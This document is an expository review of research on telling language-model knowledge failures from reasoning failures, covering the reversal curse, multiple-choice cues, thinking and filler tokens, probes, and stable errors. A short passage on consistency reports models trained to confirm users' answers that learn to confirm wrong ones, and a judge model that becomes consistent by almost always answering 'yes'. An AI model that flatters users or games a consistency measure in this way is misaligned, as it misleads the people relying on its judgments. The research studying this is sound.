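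These gains fit the view that ordinary training does not teach the reverse link, but they do not prove it. Backwards text teaches the link directly, so it would also help a model that already had the link but could not recall it. A better test is to teach a model to reverse other facts. In the Pythia experiment by Jang, Kim and Lee, practice on other facts enabled a model to retrieve new ones in an unfamiliar format. If models fail reverse questions because they cannot recall a link they already have, practice at reversing other facts should help too.

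So far, training a model on some facts in both orders has not taught it to reverse others. Berglund and colleagues included 30 more people whose facts appeared in both orders, and the reverse scores for people whose facts appeared in only one order stayed at zero. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used a much larger set of examples. They trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, 19,800 of them in both orders, and tested it on the reverse of the other 200. With ordinary next-word training, its accuracy was still close to zero. This is hard to explain if the model had stored the 200 reverse links and lacked only a general way to retrieve them.

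### Evidence that the model fails to recall the link

Calderon and colleagues argue that larger models do have the link. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers reason that a model that had learned only one direction should struggle with reverse questions in any format. They conclude that models can recognise the reverse answer but often fail to produce it.

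Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The researchers take this as further evidence that the model has the facts but needs help to recall them.

GPT-5's 74% does not show that it can reverse facts it learned in one order, because other pages in its training data may have stated many of these Wikipedia facts the other way round. The order on Wikipedia may not be the more common one. Among the facts that the stronger models did not know, 40–50% failed only on reverse questions and another 15–30% failed in both directions. The remaining 20–45% must have failed only on direct questions, so the models could get from the item that comes second on Wikipedia to the one that comes first, but not the other way.

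Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding also covers only one direction, because the model has to supply only what the passage names second. A model that has learned only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk passes. If it then fails to get from the Boardwalk to Oasis, the method classifies this as a recall failure, although the test doesn't check whether the weights hold that link. The researchers found the same gap when they included facts that the models had not encoded. This rules out a bias in the choice of facts but doesn't answer the objection.

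Some reverse questions also contain extra clues. For example, the question about which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival includes the director's name, Paola Cortellesi, because many films could have premiered there. A model could answer it by knowing only that Cortellesi directed *There's Still Tomorrow*.

### What a list of answers gives away

The argument from multiple choice has a more basic weakness, because the question lists the right answer. A model asked which of four bands played its first show at the Boardwalk can recall where each band first played and choose the one that matches. It needs only the direct link, from band to club.

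A tester has to know the order in which the model learned each fact to tell whether training stored a two-way link or the model is working from the candidates. With a two-way link, the model should succeed at multiple choice after training in either order. If it works from the candidates using whatever it learned, its success should depend on the order.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, ran this experiment with the invented people from Berglund and colleagues. They trained six Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the range of scores across the models. Scores on open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the reply. On multiple-choice questions, guessing among the four options would score 25%.

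| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (direct) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name (direct) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Description (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

After name-first training, the models could rarely produce the name but usually picked it from a list. This is a more extreme version of what Calderon and colleagues found, and these models had certainly seen each fact in only one order. After description-first training, the same models did no better than guessing on either kind of multiple-choice question. A two-way link between names and descriptions would not produce this difference. A loose association formed by their appearing together would not produce it either, because they appear together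 equally often in both kinds of training.

Lin and colleagues suggest that models start from names when they answer questions about people. They asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, and in 70–100% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question, the fact began with a name. One model had learned that the composer of the invented symphony "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne, with the description before the name. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the symphony and chose him. Starting from a name works if the model has learned to go from names to descriptions, but not if it has learned only the reverse.

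For the models trained name first, writing the fact down raised scores when the question gave one name and asked for the description, in one case from 65.3% to 97.3%. But it lowered scores when the question gave a description and four names, in one case from 72.3% to 33.0%. A likely reason is that the model has to choose one of the four names before it can recall anything about that name.

Llama models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did smaller models trained on invented books and their plots. Models may start from names because ordinary text often does. In a sample of Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, Lin and colleagues found the name in the subject about 77% of the time.

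Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is probably a problem of backward recall, because success in multiple choice suggests that models grasp that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent. The results after description-first training count against this conclusion. After that training, the models could name Uriah Hawthorne when asked directly who composed the symphony, but could not pick him from a list. A multiple-choice score can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of whether a model has a particular link.

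GPT-5 may not work from names in the same way, but its success in multiple choice no longer shows that it has the reverse link. The gain from thinking doesn't show this either, because a model that thinks before answering can list some Manchester bands itself and then recall where each first played, using only the direct link.

The answers that Calderon and colleagues collected could also show how often a model that fails both direct questions about a fact still picks the right answer to the reverse question from a list. If the model relies on the direct link to pick the answer, its score on these facts should drop towards 25%. The comparison would have to account for popularity, since a model may have stored little information about an obscure band. A cleaner test would avoid showing the answer and compare the probability of the right name with the probabilities of other names, as Berglund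 and colleagues did with GPT-3. A link too weak to produce the answer should still raise the probability of the right name.

### Two directions as two entries

Another possible explanation is that knowledge depends on the form of the question, so that "from Oasis to the Boardwalk" and "from the Boardwalk to Oasis" are separate entries in the weights. Training in one order would then create only one of them. This is consistent with the view that the reverse link is missing, but it also implies that models that answer correctly in both directions have learned two things instead of one.

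Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this claim in April 2026 by looking inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. They trained models to fill in hidden words in two ways. In the first, a model uses the text on both sides of a gap to predict the hidden word. In the second, an ordinary left-to-right model reads a sentence with gaps and then writes the full sentence. Both methods produced right answers to reverse questions about facts that appeared in training in only one order. On the invented celebrities, BERT-large, a 2018 model, scored 86.4% with the first method, and Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, scored 45.0% with the second.

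The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the item that the sentence names first. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. In another experiment, they never hid the item named second. The gap-filling model could then no longer produce that item even in answer to a direct question, although the item had been visible throughout training. These results support the step-by-step explanation above, in which a model learns to produce only what training makes it predict.

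To look for a shared entry, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal states just before it answered a direct and a reverse question about the same fact. Averaged over 20 facts, the two states remained far apart at every stage of processing. Because states that are far apart can still be related in a regular way, they also subtracted one state from the other and trained a simple classifier on the differences to tell a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with some other fact. The classifier could not distinguish a reverse from an unrelated fact for the left-to-right model, and for the gap-filling model it mostly failed to distinguish a reverse from another fact about the same subject. They conclude that both models store the two directions as distinct entries.

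The evidence for separate storage is weaker than the evidence about what training has to include. The model's states just before it answers should differ even if both answers came from a single store, because it is about to produce "the Boardwalk" in one case and "Oasis" in the other. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier could detect only simple, linear patterns. The models were also small and had special training, so the result may not apply to GPT-5.

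A more direct method is to change a fact in one direction and see whether the other direction changes too. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in the weights of ordinary next-word models and found that the edits did not carry over to the reverse direction. This fits separate entries for the two directions better than a single shared entry, although the edit may have changed only the route from Oasis to a shared fact, not the fact itself.

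## Telling a knowledge failure from a reasoning failure

Suppose two models each answer 72% of a set of factual questions correctly. Model A encodes 90% of the facts and recalls each of them with probability 0.8, which gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. Model B encodes only 72% of the facts but always recalls them. Their accuracy cannot show that A fails mostly at recall and B only at encoding.

Asking about each fact in a second phrasing may help. If A's recall failures are independent between phrasings, A is right on both for 0.90 × 0.80² = 57.6% of the facts, while B is right on both for 72%. A tester can then work backwards. Write e for the share of facts encoded, r for the probability of recall, p₁ for the share right on one phrasing and p₂ for the share right on both. Since p₁ = e · r and p₂ = e · r²,

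r = p₂ / p₁ and e = p₁² / p₂

For model A, this gives r = 0.8 and e = 0.9, which are the true values.

In practice, a fact that is hard to recall under one phrasing is often hard to recall under another. If A failed on the same facts under every phrasing, it would be right on both phrasings for 72% of the facts, and its answers would look exactly like B's. If the failures were only partly shared, and A were right on both phrasings for 65% of the facts, the formula would put the share of facts A encodes at 80% instead of the correct 90%.

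Reasoning errors can also produce the same scores as knowledge failures. Suppose each question needs a step beyond recall, such as whether Oasis played their first gig in the city where the band formed. Model A always gets this step right. Model C encodes 90% of the facts and always recalls them, but it gets the step right with probability 0.8. Leaving lucky guesses aside, C also scores 72%, and 57.6% on both phrasings if its reasoning errors are independent. Even in the favourable case, researchers cannot distinguish A's knowledge failures from C's reasoning-execution failures by answers alone. They have to change what the model receives or look at more than its final answers.

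### Asking for each fact separately

A tester can ask a model which city the Boardwalk was in, which city Oasis formed in, and whether the band's first gig, at the Boardwalk, was in the city where it formed. If the model answers the first two questions correctly but gets the third wrong, the error seems to be in how it combined the two facts.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) describes many such failures, in which models passed a check on each fact but then combined the facts wrongly. Reviewers examined a sample of about 250. In 70 of these, the reasoning was largely correct, and the fault lay in the answer's format or scoring. In 88 of the other 181, the model put dates in the wrong order or placed an event on the wrong side of the start or end of a period.

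Passing the check shows only that the model can recall each fact when asked for it alone. Suppose a model never makes a reasoning error but recalls each fact with probability 0.8, independently each time. When it answers a question that needs two facts it has just stated correctly, it will recall both again only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, its recall failures would look like reasoning failures.

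There is some evidence that models can fail to use facts they know. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines the inner layers of models in cases where they answered every single-fact question correctly but failed on the combined one. The fact needed for the later step was only weakly present in the early layers, and the paper concludes that a model may fail to activate a fact in a longer question even though it can state that fact alone. Controlled training on invented people also leaves it unclear whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or failed reasoning. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for people in a held-out group, they seldom answered correctly when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

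### Putting the facts in the prompt

If a prompt contains every fact a model needs and the model still answers wrongly, failure to recall those facts cannot be the cause. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) used multi-step scientific questions and a system that searches for evidence and passes it to the model. On average, the system had found the right evidence for the final answer in 87.3% of the cases where the model answered wrongly.

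Not all of these are failures of reasoning. The count includes cases where evidence for an earlier step was missing, and a model can also overlook a fact among irrelevant passages. The paper repeats the analysis for questions where the system found the evidence for every step. This rules out missing evidence as a cause, but the model could still have overlooked a fact.

A system can also retrieve the passage that a dataset lists as correct and still lack the fact it needs. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checks about 6,400 steps of multi-step questions. In 27.3% of them, the system had retrieved the listed passage, but the passage did not contain the fact that the step required. A tester who checked only whether the passage was retrieved would blame the model's reasoning for errors on these steps.

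It is safer to state each needed fact in one sentence. If the model then answers correctly, the original failure was probably a failure of knowledge, though this test can't distinguish a fact the model lacked from one it didn't recall. The added sentences may also help by indicating which facts the question depends on.

### Replacing familiar names with invented ones

When a prompt describes a famous subject, a model can answer from its weights instead of the text. In *MemoReason* (September 2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tried to prevent this. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, the numbers of injured and dead still had to add up to the total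 number of casualties.

The model has no stored knowledge of the invented subjects, and the text supplies the facts about them. Errors on these versions therefore come from reading or reasoning, unless the model lacks general knowledge that the question assumes. All nine models, released between 2024 and 2026, did worse on the invented versions when the question required reasoning and the right answer changed with the names. The table shows the change for five of them on two kinds of question whose answers changed with the names.

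| Model | Questions that need reasoning | Questions whose answer the text states |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 points | −9.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 points | −7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 points | −7.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 points | −1.9 points |

For OLMo and the two GPT-OSS models, accuracy fell about as much on questions that only required finding a stated answer as on questions that required reasoning. Unfamiliar names and numbers seem to make the text harder for these models to read, which would lower their scores on reasoning questions too. Claude and Llama show more sign of a separate effect on reasoning, but their margins of error for the two kinds of question overlap.

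Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models had skipped the reasoning and recalled the real-world answer. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched that answer, which shows that models seldom copy it into an invented story. This is weaker evidence about the original articles. A model could have relied on memory for those but not for the invented versions, because a text that no longer mentions Apollo does little to prompt recall of facts about Apollo.

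Thinking did not remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points over all questions at its lowest reasoning effort and 4.4 points at its highest, and the difference between the two losses was not significant.

### What thinking recovers

Switching thinking on doesn't change a model's weights, so when thinking corrects an answer, the weights must already have held enough information to produce the correct one, unless the model made a lucky guess. The correction does not prove that the original failure was a reasoning failure, even though thinking is a kind of reasoning.

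The results of Calderon and colleagues count against this inference. Their questions each ask for a single fact and need no chain of steps. Thinking still helped a great deal. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know when answering directly. For facts that the model had not encoded, the paper gives 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The shares of facts in each knowledge profile imply the following rates:

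| Model | Encoded facts recovered by thinking | Non-encoded facts recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was not specially trained to think, and the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. The 16% for Gemini 3 Pro is based on only about 40 facts, because the model had encoded nearly all the others.

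Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking helps models answer correctly mainly by helping them recall the fact itself, because the answer is already stored and doesn't need to be derived. They also consider two other explanations. Thinking might let a model infer the answer from other facts. It might also make the model's answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right, but thinking made the models trained for it more consistently correct across repeated tries.

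They acknowledge that inference would also work better for encoded facts, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The scoring favours encoded facts too. A model may have failed only one of the four questions about an encoded fact, so thinking has to correct only that answer. The model will more often have failed all four questions about a fact it never stored.

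Comparing rare and popular facts may not be enough to separate recall from inference. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues interpret this as thinking helping most where direct recall is weakest. But the model had far more rare facts left to recover, and thinking repaired a smaller share of its failures on them, about 55% (20.1 of 36.7 points) compared with about 73% on popular facts (11.3 of 15.4 points). A popular subject comes with more related facts, which could either remind the model of the answer or let it infer the answer.

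### Extra computation and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps with such simple questions. They tested three 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected part of SimpleQA. The other came from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who wrote [book]?"

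They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one of the first k was right. Write Tₖ for this share with thinking and Dₖ for the share with direct answers. Their summary measure is the average relative gain, with more weight on larger k:

Ω = Σ k · (Tₖ − Dₖ)/Dₖ ÷ Σ k, for k from 1 to 100

Thinking raised the share for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that the gain was larger on questions labelled as requiring reasoning or several steps, where a larger gain would be expected if thinking worked mainly by breaking problems into steps. But few questions had these labels, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

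They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. The model seems to use the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their meaning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

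The paper reports accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% for ordinary thinking. If these figures are comparable with the others, filler alone produces about three-quarters of the gain on one set and seven-eighths on the other. Ordinary thinking has a clearer advantage over filler when the model gets many tries.

This advantage seems to come partly from related facts. The researchers extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, without thinking, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order. When the researchers put the other kings' names in the prompt, it correctly answered Birendra, still without thinking. This resembles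 priming in people, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

The researchers removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the right name could remain in the list for another reason. The model might sometimes have picked it out, as in a multiple-choice question. The experiment shows that the content of thinking matters, but it may overstate how much the model recalled unaided.

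### Why a gain from thinking does not identify the failure

Thinking can make a model more likely to recall a fact, to carry out a reasoning step correctly, or both. Suppose it raises model A's probability of recall from 0.8 to 0.9, and model C's probability of reasoning correctly from 0.8 to 0.9. Both models improve from 72% to 81%, although A had a problem with knowledge and C had one with reasoning.

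Filler text helps narrow down the cause of a wrong answer. If adding filler such as "Let me think." corrects the answer, the model did not need to write out its reasoning steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered directly, but the right year after enough filler. It could have made an inference without writing it down, but there is little from which to infer that year. Allen-Zhu and Li got a different result with small models trained on synthetic biographies. Filler did not help these models judge facts they could already state, but writing the fact down did. The results may differ because of the task, or because the small models had no training in thinking.

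A wrong answer after thinking is just as hard to interpret, because the model may still know the fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests four reasoning models on trivia and finds that, by default, they don't produce the thinking that best helps them recall facts. An explicit instruction to think step by step helped, although such models don't need it for mathematics or programming. The paper also points out that thinking can help a model recall a fact without being a deduction or making sense to a human reader.

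Thinking can even introduce knowledge failures. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all these facts were true, but only 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, and the gap was much smaller, though still present, when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

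A larger comparison seems to contradict these results. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted 16 open models to write out their reasoning. Scores on benchmarks that mostly need reasoning rose for 14 models, a significant increase overall. Scores on benchmarks that mostly need knowledge rose for only nine, which was not significant. But the knowledge benchmarks were multiple choice, so the models had less to recall, and many of them had no special training in thinking. The small gain of Gemma 3 27B in Calderon and colleagues' study suggests this training matters.

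### Errors in the written reasoning

When a model writes out its steps, a reader can look for the one that went wrong. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this by hand for 583 mathematics problems that Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, answered wrongly. Some of the model's solutions contained more than one kind of error.

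| Kind of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 |
| Understanding the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 |
| Knowledge of mathematical concepts | 32 |
| Other, such as miscopying the answer | 52 |

By this count, only about 5% of the errors are failures of knowledge, but the share depends on how one separates knowledge from reasoning. The most common error, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem that did not fit, often because its conditions did not hold. Yoshida and colleagues classify this as a reasoning error. But a model that has forgotten a theorem's conditions has failed to recall part of the theorem. If all 77 cases happened this way, knowledge errors would make up about 17% of the total.

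School mathematics also requires few obscure facts, so the same model would probably make more knowledge errors on questions about history or medicine. The steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. If a model recalls more after writing "Let me think." hundreds of times, some of its computation doesn't appear in the text, and a reader can't find a mistake made in that part.

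### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity might contain information that its text does not. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish eight kinds of reasoning step, including recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion and doing arithmetic. They tested three models from the Qwen and Gemma families on mathematics and science problems. For Qwen3-8B, the probes ranked a step of the right kind above another step about 94% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier given only the text. GPT-5 labelled the steps imperfectly, agreeing with the majority of human annotators in 76% of the cases checked.

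Jeong and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on steps with factual errors (95.5%) as on steps without them (97.1%), and for recall steps there was little difference. A model that misremembers a formula therefore shows much the same signal as one that remembers it. The probes can show that the model was trying to recall something, but not whether it succeeded. The probes in *Inside-Out*, which ranked candidate answers, give more direct evidence of whether a model knows a fact.

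Wang and colleagues compared whole benchmarks, from those that mostly need recall to those that mostly need reasoning. In one test, they trained a probe to predict the right option from a model's internal state before it began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe beat a simple baseline by 69 percentage points on science questions and 22 on biomedical ones, but only 18 on logic problems and 11 on mathematics problems. This pattern is consistent with the model retrieving facts while it reads the question but working out the answers to problems later. However, the gap between 22 and 18 points is small, and the result covers only four benchmarks.

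Such signals also depend on the format of the question. Wang and colleagues measured how many internal values in the model's early layers were close to zero and found clear differences between benchmarks. When they ended every prompt with "Answer:", the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly with or without this ending. The researchers therefore describe their findings as associations and make no claims about causes.

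### Which combination narrows the diagnosis most

No single method is enough, but the first two fill each other's main gap. Asking for facts separately shows whether the model can recall them at all, and supplying them in the prompt removes the need to recall them. A tester could give the model the same multi-step question with and without the facts and compare the results:

| Facts asked alone | Full question | Full question with facts supplied | Most likely failure |
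|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Knowledge: the fact is missing or not recalled |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Recall within the larger question, or use of recalled facts |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning execution, or reading |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning or reading, perhaps with a knowledge failure as well |

Questions about single facts should be open-ended, phrased in several ways and repeated several times. Multiple choice is a poor check. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in science questions with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply in all six models. The facts supplied to the model should be single sentences, and a version of the problem with invented names can confirm that the model is not relying on its memory. If the model fails to give a fact when asked for it alone, Calderon and colleagues' test with the original passage can help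 show whether the fact is missing or the model failed to recall it.

The second row of the table is the hardest to resolve. A model may state both facts about Oasis correctly, and compare them when they are in the prompt, but still fail the full question. It may not have recalled one of the cities, or it may have recalled both in a form that later layers could not use. Turning thinking on can help separate these failures if one reads the thinking text as well as the answer. If the text gives both cities correctly, any error in the answer comes from the reasoning on that attempt. If it gives Liverpool as the city where Oasis formed, the model has failed to recall that fact. Replacing the thinking with filler text of the same length can show how much the extra computation alone helps. These tests cannot show for certain why the original direct answer was wrong, because the model produces its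 new answer by a different process.

### Two processes or two ends of one

The second row may be hard to resolve because recall and reasoning are not entirely separate. Wang and colleagues define recall as using stored information with little or no change, and reasoning as transforming or combining information through intermediate steps. Most tasks need some of each, so the researchers place benchmarks on a continuum between the two.

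The question about the tenth king of Nepal requires both knowledge and reasoning. A model has to recall the kings, put them in order and count to the tenth. If it names the seventh king, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in one test, it may have recalled the wrong person or lost count.

Tasks could form a continuum even if recall and deduction are separate processes, because a task can combine the two in any proportion. Jeong and colleagues' results show that models represent recall and deduction differently, which fits two processes. But they also found separate signals for arithmetic, algebra and four other kinds of step, so their results don't specifically support a division into exactly two.

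Interventions would be better evidence. If recall and reasoning are separate processes, researchers should be able to damage a model's recall of a fact without harming its ability to reason from that fact when the prompt supplies it. Elhelo and colleagues' removal experiments come close to half of this test, because they made models lose a fact on one task while sparing other facts. The other half would be to disable a reasoning step, such as comparing two cities, without affecting the model's ability to name either city.

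## Whether consistent answers show knowledge

If a model answers "the Haçienda" however someone asks where Oasis first played, its answers are consistent, but it doesn't know the answer. A model that answers "true" to every statement can be both consistent and right if the tester only rewords true statements.

Models can learn to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on conversations in which a user works out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms the answer. The user is right in every training example, yet the model learns to confirm wrong answers too.

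Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found a similar problem when they trained a model to be consistent. They asked models whether a chatbot's reply broke any rule on a list of up to 57, and then asked about each rule separately. With "yes" scored as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, a model is consistent if

Y(list) = max Y(rule)

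where the maximum runs over all the rules on the list. With all 57 rules, the six models they tested were inconsistent in roughly 40–80% of cases. Training made another model, Qwen3-8B, far more consistent, but it then almost always answered "yes". A model that finds every rule broken satisfies the formula every time.

### Errors that survive rewording

Wrong answers are often stable even in strong models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or shuffling the options, and made three versions for each kind of change. They scored the agreement between the answers to the original and the three versions from 0 to 1, and treated 0.8 or more as high consistency.

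| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistency is good evidence of a right answer here, since inconsistent answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong. But about 90% of all answers were highly consistent, including 60% of the wrong ones. Discarding the inconsistent answers would therefore lower the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%.

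The paper reports that 77.7% of the highly consistent errors were identical in every version, although its results at a stricter threshold imply about 96%. The counts treat each kind of change as a separate observation, so a question that a model always gets wrong can appear ten times or more, and the stable errors come from far fewer questions.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the wrong answer the model gave without sampling. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the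 larger models' errors.

A detector based on agreement between answers can't find stable errors, because those answers agree by definition. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, such a detector scored 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe of the model's internal state scored 0.79. That state therefore seems to differ somewhat between stable errors and right answers, though the probe may only be picking out answers that look unlikely.

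A second model can help identify consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The finance models failed together more often. Both were stably wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Most of the finance questions were multiple choice, which leaves fewer possible wrong answers, and some were probably hard for both models.

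Some stable errors may come from consistent errors in the training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training models of up to about 3 billion parameters on contradictory data. When the false statements followed a single coherent rule, the models generally did not learn to favour the true statements. A model trained to predict text learns regular patterns whether or not they are true. If enough web pages claimed that Oasis started at the Haçienda, a model could learn this as firmly as a fact.

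### Thinking makes wrong answers more alike

Thinking can also make a model's errors agree. To test this, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two 2025 models that can answer with or without thinking from the same weights. The September study drew eight answers to each problem in five benchmarks and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

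C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem and nₐ is the number of times the wrong answer a appears. If three of the five wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15" and "20", then C = (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

The table gives the average of C over problems with at least two wrong answers. The first three benchmarks consist of open-ended mathematics problems, and the other two are multiple choice.

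| Benchmark | 8B, no thinking | 8B, thinking | 32B, no thinking | 32B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Thinking raised C in all ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, but they involve only two models, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance. With thinking, the models also made errors on fewer and perhaps harder problems, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without thinking. C rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

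On multiple-choice questions, a model's answers can agree because it is biased toward a certain position in the list of options. In Ding's (2026) audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, agreement between samples predicted whether the most common answer was right, but no correlation exceeded 0.6. According to Althoubi, shuffling the options in that audit cut the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%. A fixed position bias can't explain Althoubi's own result, though, because the weights and the options were the same in both modes.

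The result matters for majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. If three of eight answers are right, the right answer wins when the five wrong ones all differ but loses when four of them match. Thinking should therefore make voting less useful on problems that the model mostly gets wrong. Thinking also made such problems rarer, as the share on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

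These two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning models in the study. When most answers were wrong, voting picked the right one 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agreement also remained a good guide to accuracy. On MATH-500, a right answer from Qwen3-8B had higher agreement than a wrong one about 92% of the time with thinking and 95% without. But thinking can raise a consistency score by making more answers right or by making the wrong ones match, and only the first improves the strict score. Althoubi repeated the same wording each time, so it is unclear whether wrong answers also converge when the question is reworded.

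### Misleading contexts and related questions

A model that answers a question correctly every time may still have little knowledge supporting its answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 2025 model, had answered correctly in all 30 tries. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). The researchers then added misleading context, such as a conversation in which other agents agreed that the answer was Jacob Palis. Accuracy across the 995 questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

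To predict which answers would survive, they also asked about eight related questions per fact. Their measure, from January 2026, is

S = p · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of right answers to the original question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related ones. If a model always names Viana correctly and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, S is about 0.77. If it never gets one of them right, S is zero, so a single obscure question can wipe out the score.

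The researchers tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on facts that each had answered correctly every time. When other agents misled the models, accuracy dropped by 11–19 percentage points on the 35% of facts with the highest S, and by 23–29 points on the 35% with the lowest. The models therefore tended to hold to their answers more firmly when they knew related facts, but they could still be misled about even the best-supported facts.

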